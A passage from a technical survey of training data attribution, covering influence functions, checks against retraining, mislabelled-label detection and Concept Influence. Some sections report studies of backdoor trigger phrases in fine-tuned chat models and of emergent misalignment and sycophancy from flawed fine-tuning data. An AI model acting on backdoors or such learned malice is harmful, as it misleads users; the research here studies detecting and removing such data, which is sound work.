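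These results are compatible with Ilyas and Engstrom's high scores, because their two language-model tests involved fine-tuning, while Lee and colleagues tried to follow a whole pretraining run. In both cases, the first-order derivative can be exact and still fail to predict the effect of removing training data if the final loss isn't nearly linear in the weights.

### When the extra computation is worthwhile

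| Method | What it estimates | Storage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped influence formula | First-order change in the PBRF | Final parameters and, with EK-FAC, its factors | One solve per query and a scan of the training gradients |
| TracInCP | Fall in the query's loss credited to an example | k checkpoints | k gradients per training example and query |
| SOURCE | Average effect of removal over training runs | C checkpoints and their EK-FAC factors | C times the influence formula with EK-FAC |
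| MAGIC | Exact derivative for one run | About log T optimiser states | Three to five training runs per query |
| AdamW-influence | Effect of removing an example from one step | Gradients and optimiser states along the run, usually for selected parameters | About three times the plain gradient descent version |
| Memory-Perturbation Equation | Sensitivity at the current step | Current distribution over parameters | One natural gradient per example |

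The damped formula is a reasonable first choice for finding examples for a person to inspect when a model was trained in one stage and is close to convergence. SOURCE was more accurate even for such models, but it needs checkpoints that the developer may not have kept. Its extra computation is easiest to justify when training stopped after a few epochs, or when the question is about data from an earlier stage.

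MAGIC is most useful for a few queries about one model, especially when the size of an effect matters. For a hundred queries, it needs as much computation as 300 to 500 training runs, which would be enough to retrain the model on several hundred altered datasets and measure the effects directly. On a long run, it makes sense to start with a short window of training near the behaviour of interest, retrain from the window's first checkpoint with a few dozen random subsets removed, and lengthen the window only while MAGIC's predictions match the retraining results.

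## Checking the scores against retraining

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if it were trained on changed data, so the most direct way to check the score is to train the model on that data. Researchers use four main checks, which the table lists roughly in order of how much compute they need.

| Check | What one compares | Training runs needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
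| Stability across random seeds | Scores from several models trained on the same data | A few in total | Scores that are stable but wrong |
| Removal of top-ranked examples | The query's loss after removing the top k examples and after removing k random ones | Several per query | Errors further down the ranking |
| Correlation with leave-one-out retraining | Estimated and measured effects of removing single examples | At least one per example tested | Joint effects of several examples |
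| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Predicted and actual outputs of models trained on random subsets | Dozens or hundreds, shared by all queries | Errors in the size of effects |

A random seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training data. If models that differ only in their seeds give unrelated scores, the scores reflect chance details of one training run. Agreement across seeds is weaker evidence that the scores are correct, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

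Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining comes closer to answering what most users want to know, but it needs a control. Suppose the query's loss rises by 0.3 when we remove the 50 examples ranked most helpful. That is good evidence for the scores if removing 50 random examples changes the loss by about 0.02, but no evidence if random removals change it by anything from −0.3 to 0.4.

The leave-one-out check retrains the model without each of a selection of examples in turn, then correlates the measured changes in loss with the estimates. Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the changes, while Spearman correlation uses only their order. The correlation depends on which examples are selected. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested a small convolutional network on handwritten digits. The estimates agreed well with retraining for the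 100 top-ranked examples, but much less well for 100 examples at the 30th percentile of the scores.

The LDS takes four steps:

1. Choose m random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's output for the query, such as its loss.
3. Predict each output from the scores. The predicted loss is the full model's loss plus the sum of I(z, z')/n over the removed examples.
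4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over the queries.

The four-number model from earlier has training examples 1, 2, 3 and 6, whose mean is 3. For a query of 4, the loss is 0.5 and the examples' influence scores are −2, −1, 0 and 3.

| Subset kept | Predicted loss | Mean of the subset | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 0.5 + (0 + 3)/4 = 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.125 |
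| 2, 3 | 0.5 + (−2 + 3)/4 = 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.125 |
| 2, 6 | 0.5 + (−2 + 0)/4 = 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 6 | 0.5 + (−2 − 1)/4 = −0.25 | 4.5 | 0.125 |

The predictions put the last two subsets in the wrong order. Their ranks are each off by one, so the sum of the squared rank differences d² is 2, and

LDS = 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

The mistake comes from estimating the loss with a straight line. Removing 1 and 2 moves the mean past the query to 4.5, but the estimated loss keeps falling and even becomes negative. The actual loss for the subset {1, 2} is 2.5 times the prediction, but this doesn't lower the LDS because the order is right. Four subsets are also far too few for a real test, since a random ranking of four items would score 0.8 or more one time in six.

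### Why one retraining is a poor reference

Two training runs on identical data usually produce different models, and the difference can be much larger than the effect of one example. Basu and colleagues encountered this with a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. For two test images, the correlation between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining was below 0.15. They then gave the original model the same two extra epochs of training that each retrained model had received, without removing any examples, and the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other.

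This noise limits how well even a perfect method can do. Suppose the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation of 0.001, while repeated runs on the same data have a standard deviation of 0.01. An exact estimate of every effect would then have an expected correlation of 0.10 with measurements from one retraining per example. Averaging 100 retrainings per example would raise the correlation to 0.71, and averaging 1,600 would raise it to 0.97. If removing each of 100 examples alone raises the loss by 0.001, removing all 100 together might raise it by 0.1, which a single run could detect. Basu and colleagues suggest testing groups in large models for this reason, and the LDS has the same advantage.

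K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, measured the instability. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images to tell handwritten zeros from ones, changing one aspect of training at a time. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the scores from pairs of models.

| Score | Different initial parameters | Different data order | Different batch size |
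|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence functions | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracInCP | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Cosine of the gradients | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The influence functions used the exact inverse of the damped Hessian, so an inaccurate solver can't explain the instability, although small changes in the damping also changed the scores a lot. When the initial parameters differed, the highest-scoring tenth of the examples still overlapped by 26 percent, compared with 10 percent for random selections. The classifiers were at least 95 percent accurate, so most examples probably had very little effect to measure. The cosine scores were far more stable, but they were among the least useful for finding deliberately corrupted training examples in a later test by K and Søgaard.

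K and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out retraining is an unsuitable standard for judging the other methods. They recommend averaging the scores over several models, which made all the methods much more stable. Deng and colleagues note that some of these models can be checkpoints of one model, or copies of it with different units switched off at random. This can also improve the scores, and it takes less computation than training every model separately.

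### Predicting a distribution of models

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not invalid. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models determined by the dataset. The task is then to predict how removing an example would change that distribution.

Removing a training example can change the average output, its variance, or the whole distribution of outputs. The Wasserstein distance measures the change in the whole distribution by how far the outputs of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. A different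 example had the largest effect on the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested their view of leave-one-out effects by removing each of several training examples in turn and retraining a model many times without it. Estimates from unrolling had almost no correlation with the outputs of individual runs, but a clear correlation with the averages over runs.

Even with a fixed random seed and batch size, leaving out one example can change which batch each later example falls into. The resulting small differences can then grow until training ends at a different solution.

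The paper's main theorem links this approach to influence functions through unrolling, in which each later step multiplies the accumulated shift by I − ηH. In the three-point model, near the minimum and with a learning rate of 0.1, removing the third point adds −0.107 to the slope at each step, while the shift from earlier steps is multiplied by 0.533. The total converges to −0.107/(1 − 0.533), or −0.230, which is the influence estimate for that point.

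The theorem extends this to stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses. As training continues, the unrolled derivative converges to the influence function plus a component in the flat directions of the loss. Training doesn't shrink the shift in those directions, so that component depends on the history of the run. The proof requires a learning rate that falls at a suitable pace, fast enough convergence to a local minimum (not necessarily unique), and a gradient on z with no component in the flat directions. Adding H⁻¹∇L(z)/n to the parameters of each of many trained models therefore gives approximately a sample of models trained without z.

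Unlike the proximal Bregman response function, this interpretation of the formula describes actual retraining, though only on average over runs. But it applies to long training and small changes, and training of many networks stops well before that limit. In a regression predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the unrolled derivative and the influence function rose to about 0.9 late in training, and was higher with smaller learning rates.

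Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that influence functions scored as most harmful, then retrained an image transformer. Accuracy improved when they chose the images separately for each seed, and more when they averaged the scores over ten models. This agrees with K and Søgaard's practical advice.

### Deeper and wider networks

Averaging can't correct an estimate that is wrong on average. Basu and colleagues found that estimates got worse as networks grew. They began with the Iris dataset of 150 flowers, which is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

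The next tests used larger image networks, all trained with weight decay. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the 40 top-ranked training images, using the test image with the highest loss as the query.

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

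With 40 images, unrelated rankings would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The difference between the two ResNets on MNIST could therefore be chance, but the drop from 0.87 to 0.22 is too large to be. The effect of weight decay was less consistent than on Iris. Without weight decay, the correlation for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.42 to 0.69. Correlations also varied widely by query, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small convolutional network.

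Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing.

They also criticise how both studies measured accuracy. The Spearman correlation was 0.85 both in a case where the estimated and measured effects matched closely and in one where they clearly didn't. To save computation, both studies started each retraining from the parameters of the finished model. On Iris the query's loss then settled smoothly, but on MNIST it fluctuated, which suggests that the model had left its original minimum.

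However, when Epifano and colleagues tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation fell sharply with size, as it had for Basu and colleagues. It was significant only for the smallest network. The reply gives good reason to doubt the conclusions about tiny networks, and to doubt that leave-one-out correlations measure only the quality of the estimate. It provides no evidence that influence functions are accurate for large networks.

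### Fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, used LoRA to fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They compared DataInf, LiSSA and the plain gradient dot product with a baseline that ranks training examples by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. For each query, they checked whether the top-ranked example belonged to the query's category. The backdoor tests used prompts with a trigger phrase that makes the model give harmful answers. The table shows how often each kind of method was right for Llama 2.

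| Task | Gradient methods | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 40 | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 250 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotion of a sentence (five classes) | 27–33% | 88.5% |
| Grammatical transformation (ten classes) | 14–39% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problem (ten classes) | 98–99% | 100% |
| Backdoor with one trigger phrase | 72–73% | 100% |
| Backdoor with five trigger phrases | 26–43% | 100% |

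One query was a request for instructions on insider trading. DataInf's top-ranked training example was about recycling paper, while the embeddings selected one about identity theft.

An example can belong to the same category without having a large effect, and testing for category matches suits a similarity measure. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the models trained on the embedding method's selections were more accurate. On arithmetic, all the selections did about as well as the full dataset. This is stronger evidence against the gradient methods, although it measures how useful the examples are on their own, not the effect of removing them.

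Li and colleagues suggest three causes, one of which is approximation error. They argue that when the Hessian has low rank, its damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, so correcting for curvature makes almost no difference. This would explain why the methods with and without the correction often scored alike. But the argument fails in directions of high curvature. If the curvature is 1 and λ is 0.01, the damped inverse is 0.99, whereas 1/λ is 100. Training gradients tend to lie in these directions, since the usual substitutes for the Hessian are averages of products of gradients. Heavy damping or a poor approximation of the inverse could also explain the similar scores.

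Another suggested cause is uncertain convergence. The gradient methods' accuracy rose and fell during fine-tuning, while the embedding method's accuracy stayed high.

They consider the definition itself the most fundamental cause, because a change in the parameters need not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless examples and fine-tuning on harmful ones both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered changed by 0.24 percentage points after the harmless fine-tuning and 90.7 after the harmful. This is weak evidence against influence functions, because the score multiplies the parameter shift by the query's gradient, so two shifts of the same length can produce very different scores.

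The gradient scores may also have done badly because the formulas didn't scale the gradients to equal length, so examples with large gradients dominated the scores. In Ilyas and Engstrom's test on a model fine-tuned with LoRA, only the exact derivative predicted the results of retraining, which also suggests that the approximations are the main problem.

### Training with and without a known property

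*Under the Influence* tests influence functions on pretraining. The researchers chose a property X and trained two models from the same initial parameters, one on all the training data and one on the data without every sentence they could find that contained X. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, because its success on those presumably came from the sentences the second model lacked. They then checked how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained X.

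The GPT-2-style models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The grammatical tests used pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, with only one sentence in each pair correct. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference in their influence on the correct and incorrect sentences. The factual tests covered relations such as a country's capital, and the researchers counted a sentence as containing the fact if it mentioned both entities. Each ranking covered about 5 million sentences.

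They compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. The table gives the results for the largest models. Accuracy is the share of test items a model got right, and the last two columns refer to the top ten sentences.

| Property | Accuracy with and without X | Best influence method: top ten containing X | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% and 91% | 86% | Lower |
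| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% and 45% | Up to 51% | About the same |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% and 54% | Up to 51% | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75% and 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 19% and 15% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% and 17% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best influence method on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was best on facts, and gradient similarity was the weakest overall. The comparison on facts put keyword search at a disadvantage, because the two versions of a fact differ only in the answer, so the difference in their keyword scores depended on the answer alone. Keyword search improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct version only. This ranking is also more realistic, since someone investigating a model often has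 no matched incorrect sentence. For the influence methods, it worked almost as well as ranking by the difference on three of the five kinds of property, but not on "anymore" or "himself".

Many of the top-ranked sentences without X were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" may help the model match the pronoun to the noun. For facts from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19 percent mentioned both. Others were fragments without a verb, such as a place name and a date. The researchers think scaling all gradients to the same length gave too much weight to single words in very short texts.

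The factual results are based on fewer cases. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four points, which left 52 usable facts for the general corpus and 261 for Wikipedia. Each model also had only one seed, so some of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

The design shows that the removed sentences mattered as a set, but not that the top ten mattered most. Deng and colleagues describe a test by TRAK's developers that removed different sets of examples and retrained the model. Removing the examples that TRAK ranked highest lowered the model's performance on facts more than removing the examples that BM25 found, and even more than removing the examples labelled as stating those facts. A low share of matching sentences therefore doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Keyword search may still be better for finding where a fact appears in the training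 data.

### Why group effects don't add up

The effect of removing one example depends on which others remain, so the effect of removing a group can differ from the sum of the individual effects, even if each of those is exact. This can happen with near-duplicates, as with the identical examples in the discussion of TracIn. K and Søgaard describe a classifier in which removing either of two nearby points hardly moves the boundary, but removing both moves it completely.

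In the four-number model with the query 4, removing the 3 leaves the loss unchanged, removing the 6 raises it by 1.5, and removing both raises it by 2.625. The 3 has no effect while the 6 balances the small numbers, but once the 6 is gone, removing the 3 raises the loss by a further 1.125.

The joint effect can also be smaller than the sum. Removing the 1 lowers the loss by 0.444 and removing the 2 lowers it by 0.278, which add up to 0.722. Removing both lowers it by only 0.375, because the mean moves past the query.

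Rescaled influence functions also add up separate estimates, so anyone planning to remove a group should test removing groups of about that size.

### A protocol

The thresholds below are rules of thumb for developers who can retrain the model, or at least repeat its last stage of training.

1. Train eight models from different seeds and split them into two sets of four. Average the scores within each set and compare the top tenth of the examples. If the two lists overlap by little more than 10 percent, stop, because the ranking is mostly chance.
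2. Rank the same examples by embedding similarity, and by keyword search if they are text. If the aim is to find related examples and these methods do it as well, use them instead.
3. Choose about ten queries, including ordinary ones as well as the worst errors. For each, remove the top-ranked examples and retrain from several seeds, then do the same with equal numbers of random examples. Stop if the effects of the top-ranked examples fall within the range for random removals.
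4. If the size of an effect matters, or if the plan is to remove a group, compute the LDS on at least 50 subsets that leave out the share of the data to be removed. For a single query, 50 subsets can give an LDS of up to about 0.28 by chance, so stop if the result is no higher than that. If the LDS is high but the predicted changes are several times too large or too small, use the scores only for ranking.
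5. Train each subset a second time from another seed and correlate the two sets of outputs. If they disagree with each other, a low LDS may be the fault of the reference, and the test needs more runs or larger removals.

Passing these tests supports the scores only for the model, training recipe and kind of query tested. If retraining isn't feasible, a person can still use the scores to choose which examples to read, but the scores alone are not enough to justify deleting data or blaming whoever supplied it.

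## Finding mislabelled and low-quality training examples

Influence scores can help people decide which training examples to check first. This matters most when a dataset is too large to read in full and many labels are wrong. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, cite estimates that 8 to 20 percent of labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

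The standard method uses self-influence, I(z, z) = ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z), which is a training example's influence score on its own loss. It has five steps:

1. Train the model on all the data, including any wrong labels. Set aside a test set whose labels someone has checked.
2. Compute the self-influence of every training example.
3. Sort the examples from the highest score to the lowest and inspect them from the top. Stop when new batches contain hardly more errors than a random batch would.
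4. Correct the wrong labels, remove examples that nobody can label, and leave the rest alone.
5. Retrain the model and measure its performance on the clean test set. As a control, repeat the process with the same number of inspections, but in order of loss.

### Why wrong labels get high scores

Dividing self-influence by n gives the first-order estimate of how much an example's loss would rise after retraining without it. Suppose one photograph of a dog has the label "fish". The other dog photographs in the training set train the model to predict "dog", so the loss on this photograph is high. Only the photograph itself trains the model to predict "fish" for it, so removing it would raise the loss further.

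In linear regression without regularisation, self-influence separates into two factors:

I(z, z)/n = 2 × loss × leverage.

The score is therefore high if the model fits an example badly, if the example's features are unusual, or both.

A rare but correctly labelled example can also have high self-influence. If a dataset has only one photograph of a dog underwater, its features are unusual and the model may fit it badly. Self-influence finds examples that are hard to predict from the rest of the data, so a person still has to judge whether the label is wrong.

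The three points from the earlier regression example, with a fitted slope of 1.643, show how self-influence differs from loss.

| Point | Loss | Leverage | Self-influence | Loss if the line is fitted without the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| (2, 2) | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| (3, 6) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 2.21 | 4.50 |

Ranking by loss puts (2, 2) first, although it lies on the line y = x with (1, 1). The odd point, (3, 6), has a lower loss because it pulls the fitted line towards itself. Self-influence ranks (3, 6) first because its leverage is high. The last column gives the same order as self-influence without using a Hessian. For a larger dataset, cross-validation gives a similar figure, for example by computing the loss on each fifth of the data with a model trained on the other four fifths.

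These numbers don't show whether the 6 is a mistake. If the true relationship gets steeper as x grows, (3, 6) may be the most informative of the three points.

If the 6 is a mistake, correcting it to 3 is better than deleting the point. Both give the same slope, but the variance of a fitted slope is inversely proportional to Σx², which is 14 with the corrected point and 5 without it. Keeping the point therefore makes the slope less sensitive to noise in the remaining labels.

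Scores that scale every gradient to the same length can't identify mislabelled or low-quality examples, because every example's score on itself becomes 1. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) shows that one normalised score doesn't depend on the labels if the model has a single output. It also proposes a label-free score that measures how much more uncertain a prediction would be without certain examples. Such scores are meant for explaining predictions, where outliers and mislabelled examples tend to take the top places in an ordinary influence ranking.

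### Scoring against a small trusted set

Alternatively, one can collect a small trusted set of examples with carefully checked labels and compute each training example's average influence score on it. Training examples with negative scores raise the loss on the trusted set, so a person inspects the most negative first. This approach relies on the assumption, stated in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025), that correctly labelled examples lower the loss on clean data and mislabelled ones raise it.

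Scoring training examples by their average influence on a trusted set takes less computation than self-influence if the model needs an iterative solver such as LiSSA. The average score equals ḡᵀH⁻¹∇L(z), where ḡ is the average gradient on the trusted set, so one solve is enough for the whole training set, while self-influence needs a separate solve for every training example. With EK-FAC, the difference in computation is small.

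The two approaches can disagree completely when many examples share the same error. Suppose the regression data contains ten copies of (3, 6), perhaps because one annotator misread the instructions. The slope rises to 1.95, close to the slope of 2 that would fit these copies exactly. The table compares the scores with one copy and with ten, using (4, 4) as the trusted example.

| Point | Self-influence, one copy | Trusted score, one copy | Self-influence, ten copies | Trusted score, ten copies |
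|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.09 | 1.42 | 0.11 | 1.81 |
| (2, 2) | 1.42 | 5.67 | 1.81 | 7.26 |
| (3, 6), each | 2.21 | −7.08 | 0.03 | −0.91 |

When the training set contains ten copies of a mislabelled example, self-influence ranks those copies last, because removing one would hardly change the loss on it while the other nine remain. Measuring influence on the loss of a trusted example still identifies all ten as harmful.

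A negative trusted score doesn't prove that a label is wrong. In their hospital experiment, Koh and Liang removed 20 children from the training data, leaving only four, and the model misclassified another child. Each of the four was 30 to 40 times as influential on that prediction as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned to hospital were harmful, though their labels were correct. The error came from removing the 20 children, and deleting these three as well would have left only one child in the training data.

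Averaging scores over the trusted set can also hide errors, because an example that helps the model on one class and harms it on another may have an average score near zero. One remedy is to compute a separate score for each class.

Self-influence is the natural choice when nobody has checked any labels and the errors are probably scattered. A trusted set is better for systematic errors, or when the model will be used on data that differs from its training data. The trusted set must include the kinds of case that the errors affect, and its labels must come from people who don't share the original annotators' misunderstandings. The final evaluation needs separate data, since choosing examples by their effect on a test set makes the results on that set look too good.

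### How many errors the scores find

Most experiments deliberately change a known share of the labels, then count how many of the changed labels can be recovered by checking examples in ranked order. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a random 20 percent of the data contains a fifth of the errors on average, while a perfect ranking puts them all in the first 10 percent.

Koh and Liang flipped 10 percent of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression to recognise spam. They then simulated a person inspecting the emails in order of self-influence, in order of training loss, or at random, and correcting the flipped labels. Over 40 repeats with different labels flipped, inspecting by self-influence found the errors fastest. Logistic regression on word counts suits the method well, because emails with rare words can have high leverage and therefore a misleadingly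 low loss.

Randomly flipped labels are often easy to spot. Pruthi and colleagues used more realistic errors to test TracIn, which adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints. They trained a model on correct data, then gave 10 percent of the examples the wrong label with the highest probability under that model. For example, a handwritten 4 would become a 9 more often than a 0.

Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of influence method makes only a modest difference to this task:

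- *Integrated Influence* (2025) compared several methods on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 10 percent of the labels flipped. All had a similar AUC, which is the probability that a random mislabelled example scores above a random correct one.
- *f-INE* (2025) tested a score designed to allow for randomness in training, on MNIST with 20 percent of the labels wrong. On average it found about as many errors as TracIn, 3.83 percent more than influence functions and 13.85 percent more than TRAK.
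- *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) flipped 20 percent of the labels in five language-classification datasets and fine-tuned models with LoRA. Compressing the gradients by randomly dropping entries worked about as well as random projection or principal components, and sometimes better.

One likely reason is that a wrong label produces a large gradient, which raises the self-influence score whatever the method does about curvature.

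Myrtakis and colleagues used a single influence method, TracIn on the last layer, and compared four ways of turning its scores into a ranking. They used three image datasets and three tabular ones, usually with 10 percent of the examples corrupted, and repeated each experiment five times. Self-influence was best at finding labels changed at random. The sum of an example's influences on a clean validation set was worst, because positive and negative effects cancelled. Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation but also hides which examples are helpful and which are harmful.

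Self-influence did much worse when all the wrong labels were in one class, especially for models trained from scratch. It also did worse when fewer labels were wrong, in tests where the share ranged from 1 to 30 percent. Part of that decline comes from measuring performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged examples that are errors. Randomly flagging as many examples as there are errors would score 0.30 when 30 percent of the labels are wrong, but 0.01 when 1 percent are.

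Trusted-set scoring worked well on a simple example of one-sided errors. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) trained a small network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s after relabelling 20 percent of the 9s as 4s, which made about a tenth of the 11,791 training labels wrong. The paper scored each training image by its average influence on the test images that the network got wrong. One threshold flagged almost 90 percent of the flipped labels and only 0.40 percent of the correct ones. In total, it flagged about 1,110 images, or 9 percent of the data, and about 96 percent of those were mislabelled.

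In a cleaner dataset, a smaller share of the flagged images would be errors. If the two detection rates stayed the same, that share would be about 69 percent if 1 percent of the labels were wrong, and 18 percent if 0.1 percent were wrong.

The method was much less accurate on chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues took scans showing fluid around the lungs and relabelled 20 percent of them as healthy. They computed the curvature for only the last layer of a ResNet-18. The relabelled scans still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled scans also had high scores. For one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training scans had been relabelled, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

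### Loss and confidence as baselines

Influence scores are worth computing only if they find more errors than simpler methods. The simplest is to rank examples by loss, which training computes anyway. With cross-entropy loss, this is the same as ranking them by the probability the model assigns to their label, lowest first.

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes two stronger methods. Confident learning uses a model's predicted probabilities to estimate which labels are wrong. One version flags the examples in each class whose given label has the lowest predicted probability. Ranking within classes keeps a difficult class from filling the whole list. The probabilities should come from cross-validation, so that the model predicting each example's label wasn't trained on that example.

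The other method, area under the margin, averages over training the gap between the model's score for the assigned label and its highest score for any other label. A mislabelled example tends to have a small or negative gap until the network memorises it. To set a threshold, the method moves a small share of the examples into an invented class, so that their labels are certainly wrong. It then flags every other example whose average gap is below the 99th percentile for this group.

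The evidence that self-influence beats these methods is weak. Koh and Liang compared it with training loss, the weakest of them, on a linear model. Neither Myrtakis and colleagues nor Jørgensen and colleagues compared their scores with loss or confidence. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than loss, but that doesn't mean it finds more errors. *SG-OIF* (2025) does include small-loss selection and confident learning among its baselines, alongside TracIn.

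It makes sense to start with cross-validated confidence. To test whether influence adds anything, a developer can change the labels of a few hundred examples to plausible wrong ones, train the model, and count how many of these examples each method ranks in the top 5 percent. If influence finds no more than confidence does, the extra computation isn't worthwhile. If the two methods find different errors, inspecting the top of both lists is a better use of time than going further down one.

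### Scoring language-model data against a concept

The replies in a language model's fine-tuning data can't be checked against a small set of classes. A fluent reply can still teach the model something unwanted, such as giving reckless medical advice. To find such replies, developers can rank training examples by their influence on an example of the unwanted behaviour, but the top-ranked ones often resemble that example in wording rather than in behaviour.

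Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the query's loss with a measurement inside the model. At a chosen layer, the activations for an input x' form a vector a(x'). Researchers can often find a direction v in which this vector shifts when the model displays a trait, such as malice. The strength of the trait is then v·a(x'), and giving a training example z more weight changes it at the rate

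−∇(v·a(x'))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive value means z strengthens the trait. (The paper's formula leaves out the minus sign.) The computation is otherwise the same as for an ordinary influence score, and Kowal and colleagues used EK-FAC for both.

They also derived two shortcuts that need no gradients. The first, projection difference, subtracts the activations for the untuned model's own reply from those for the training reply and projects the result onto v. The second, the vector filter, projects only the training reply's activations onto v. It is faster because the model doesn't have to write any replies, but it can flag examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway.

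The experiments used four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Fine-tuning on such narrow data can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, ranked the training examples by each method, removed different shares of them and retrained. Another language model then rated how malicious the replies were.

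Removing the top-ranked examples lowered the model's malice rating on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did best on each. Training on only the highest-ranked 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on everything. For insecure code, the rating was near 1 out of 100 with the full dataset and about ten times higher with the selected subset. The shortcuts did well on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, whose text has little to do with malice. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), projection difference was the best method on two of the datasets.

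Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with ordinary influence functions, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The first two figures exclude the time needed to compute the inverse Hessian. At these rates, 100,000 examples would take about 32 hours with Concept Influence and about an hour and a half with the vector filter.

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice rating from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice rating of 0.8. Some of the difference in malice may come from using less data, because the rating generally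 rose with the amount of training. The malice ratings are all very low on a scale of 0 to 100, so the half-flawed datasets are the stronger test.

### Deleting, reweighting or rewriting

After using the scores to pick out examples, the developer has to decide what to do with them. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the options on four language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. It studies abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

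They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 model refusals to such questions, and selected the 1,600 most helpful and the 1,600 most harmful. One helpful example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal. A harmful example paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" with a confident comparison.

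The researchers then changed one selected group of examples and retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. They deleted the group, doubled its weight, or kept its questions and replaced the replies. The new replies came from a pool of 80 general refusals or, when the aim was to weaken abstention, from 20 statements agreeing to help. As a control, they applied the same changes to random examples.

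Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak effects. It was often no better than making the same change to random examples, and sometimes the effect was in the wrong direction. Other weights and group sizes did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting examples had much larger effects, which grew with the number rewritten. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer.

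| Model | Original data | Random replies rewritten as refusals | Helpful replies rewritten | Harmful replies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
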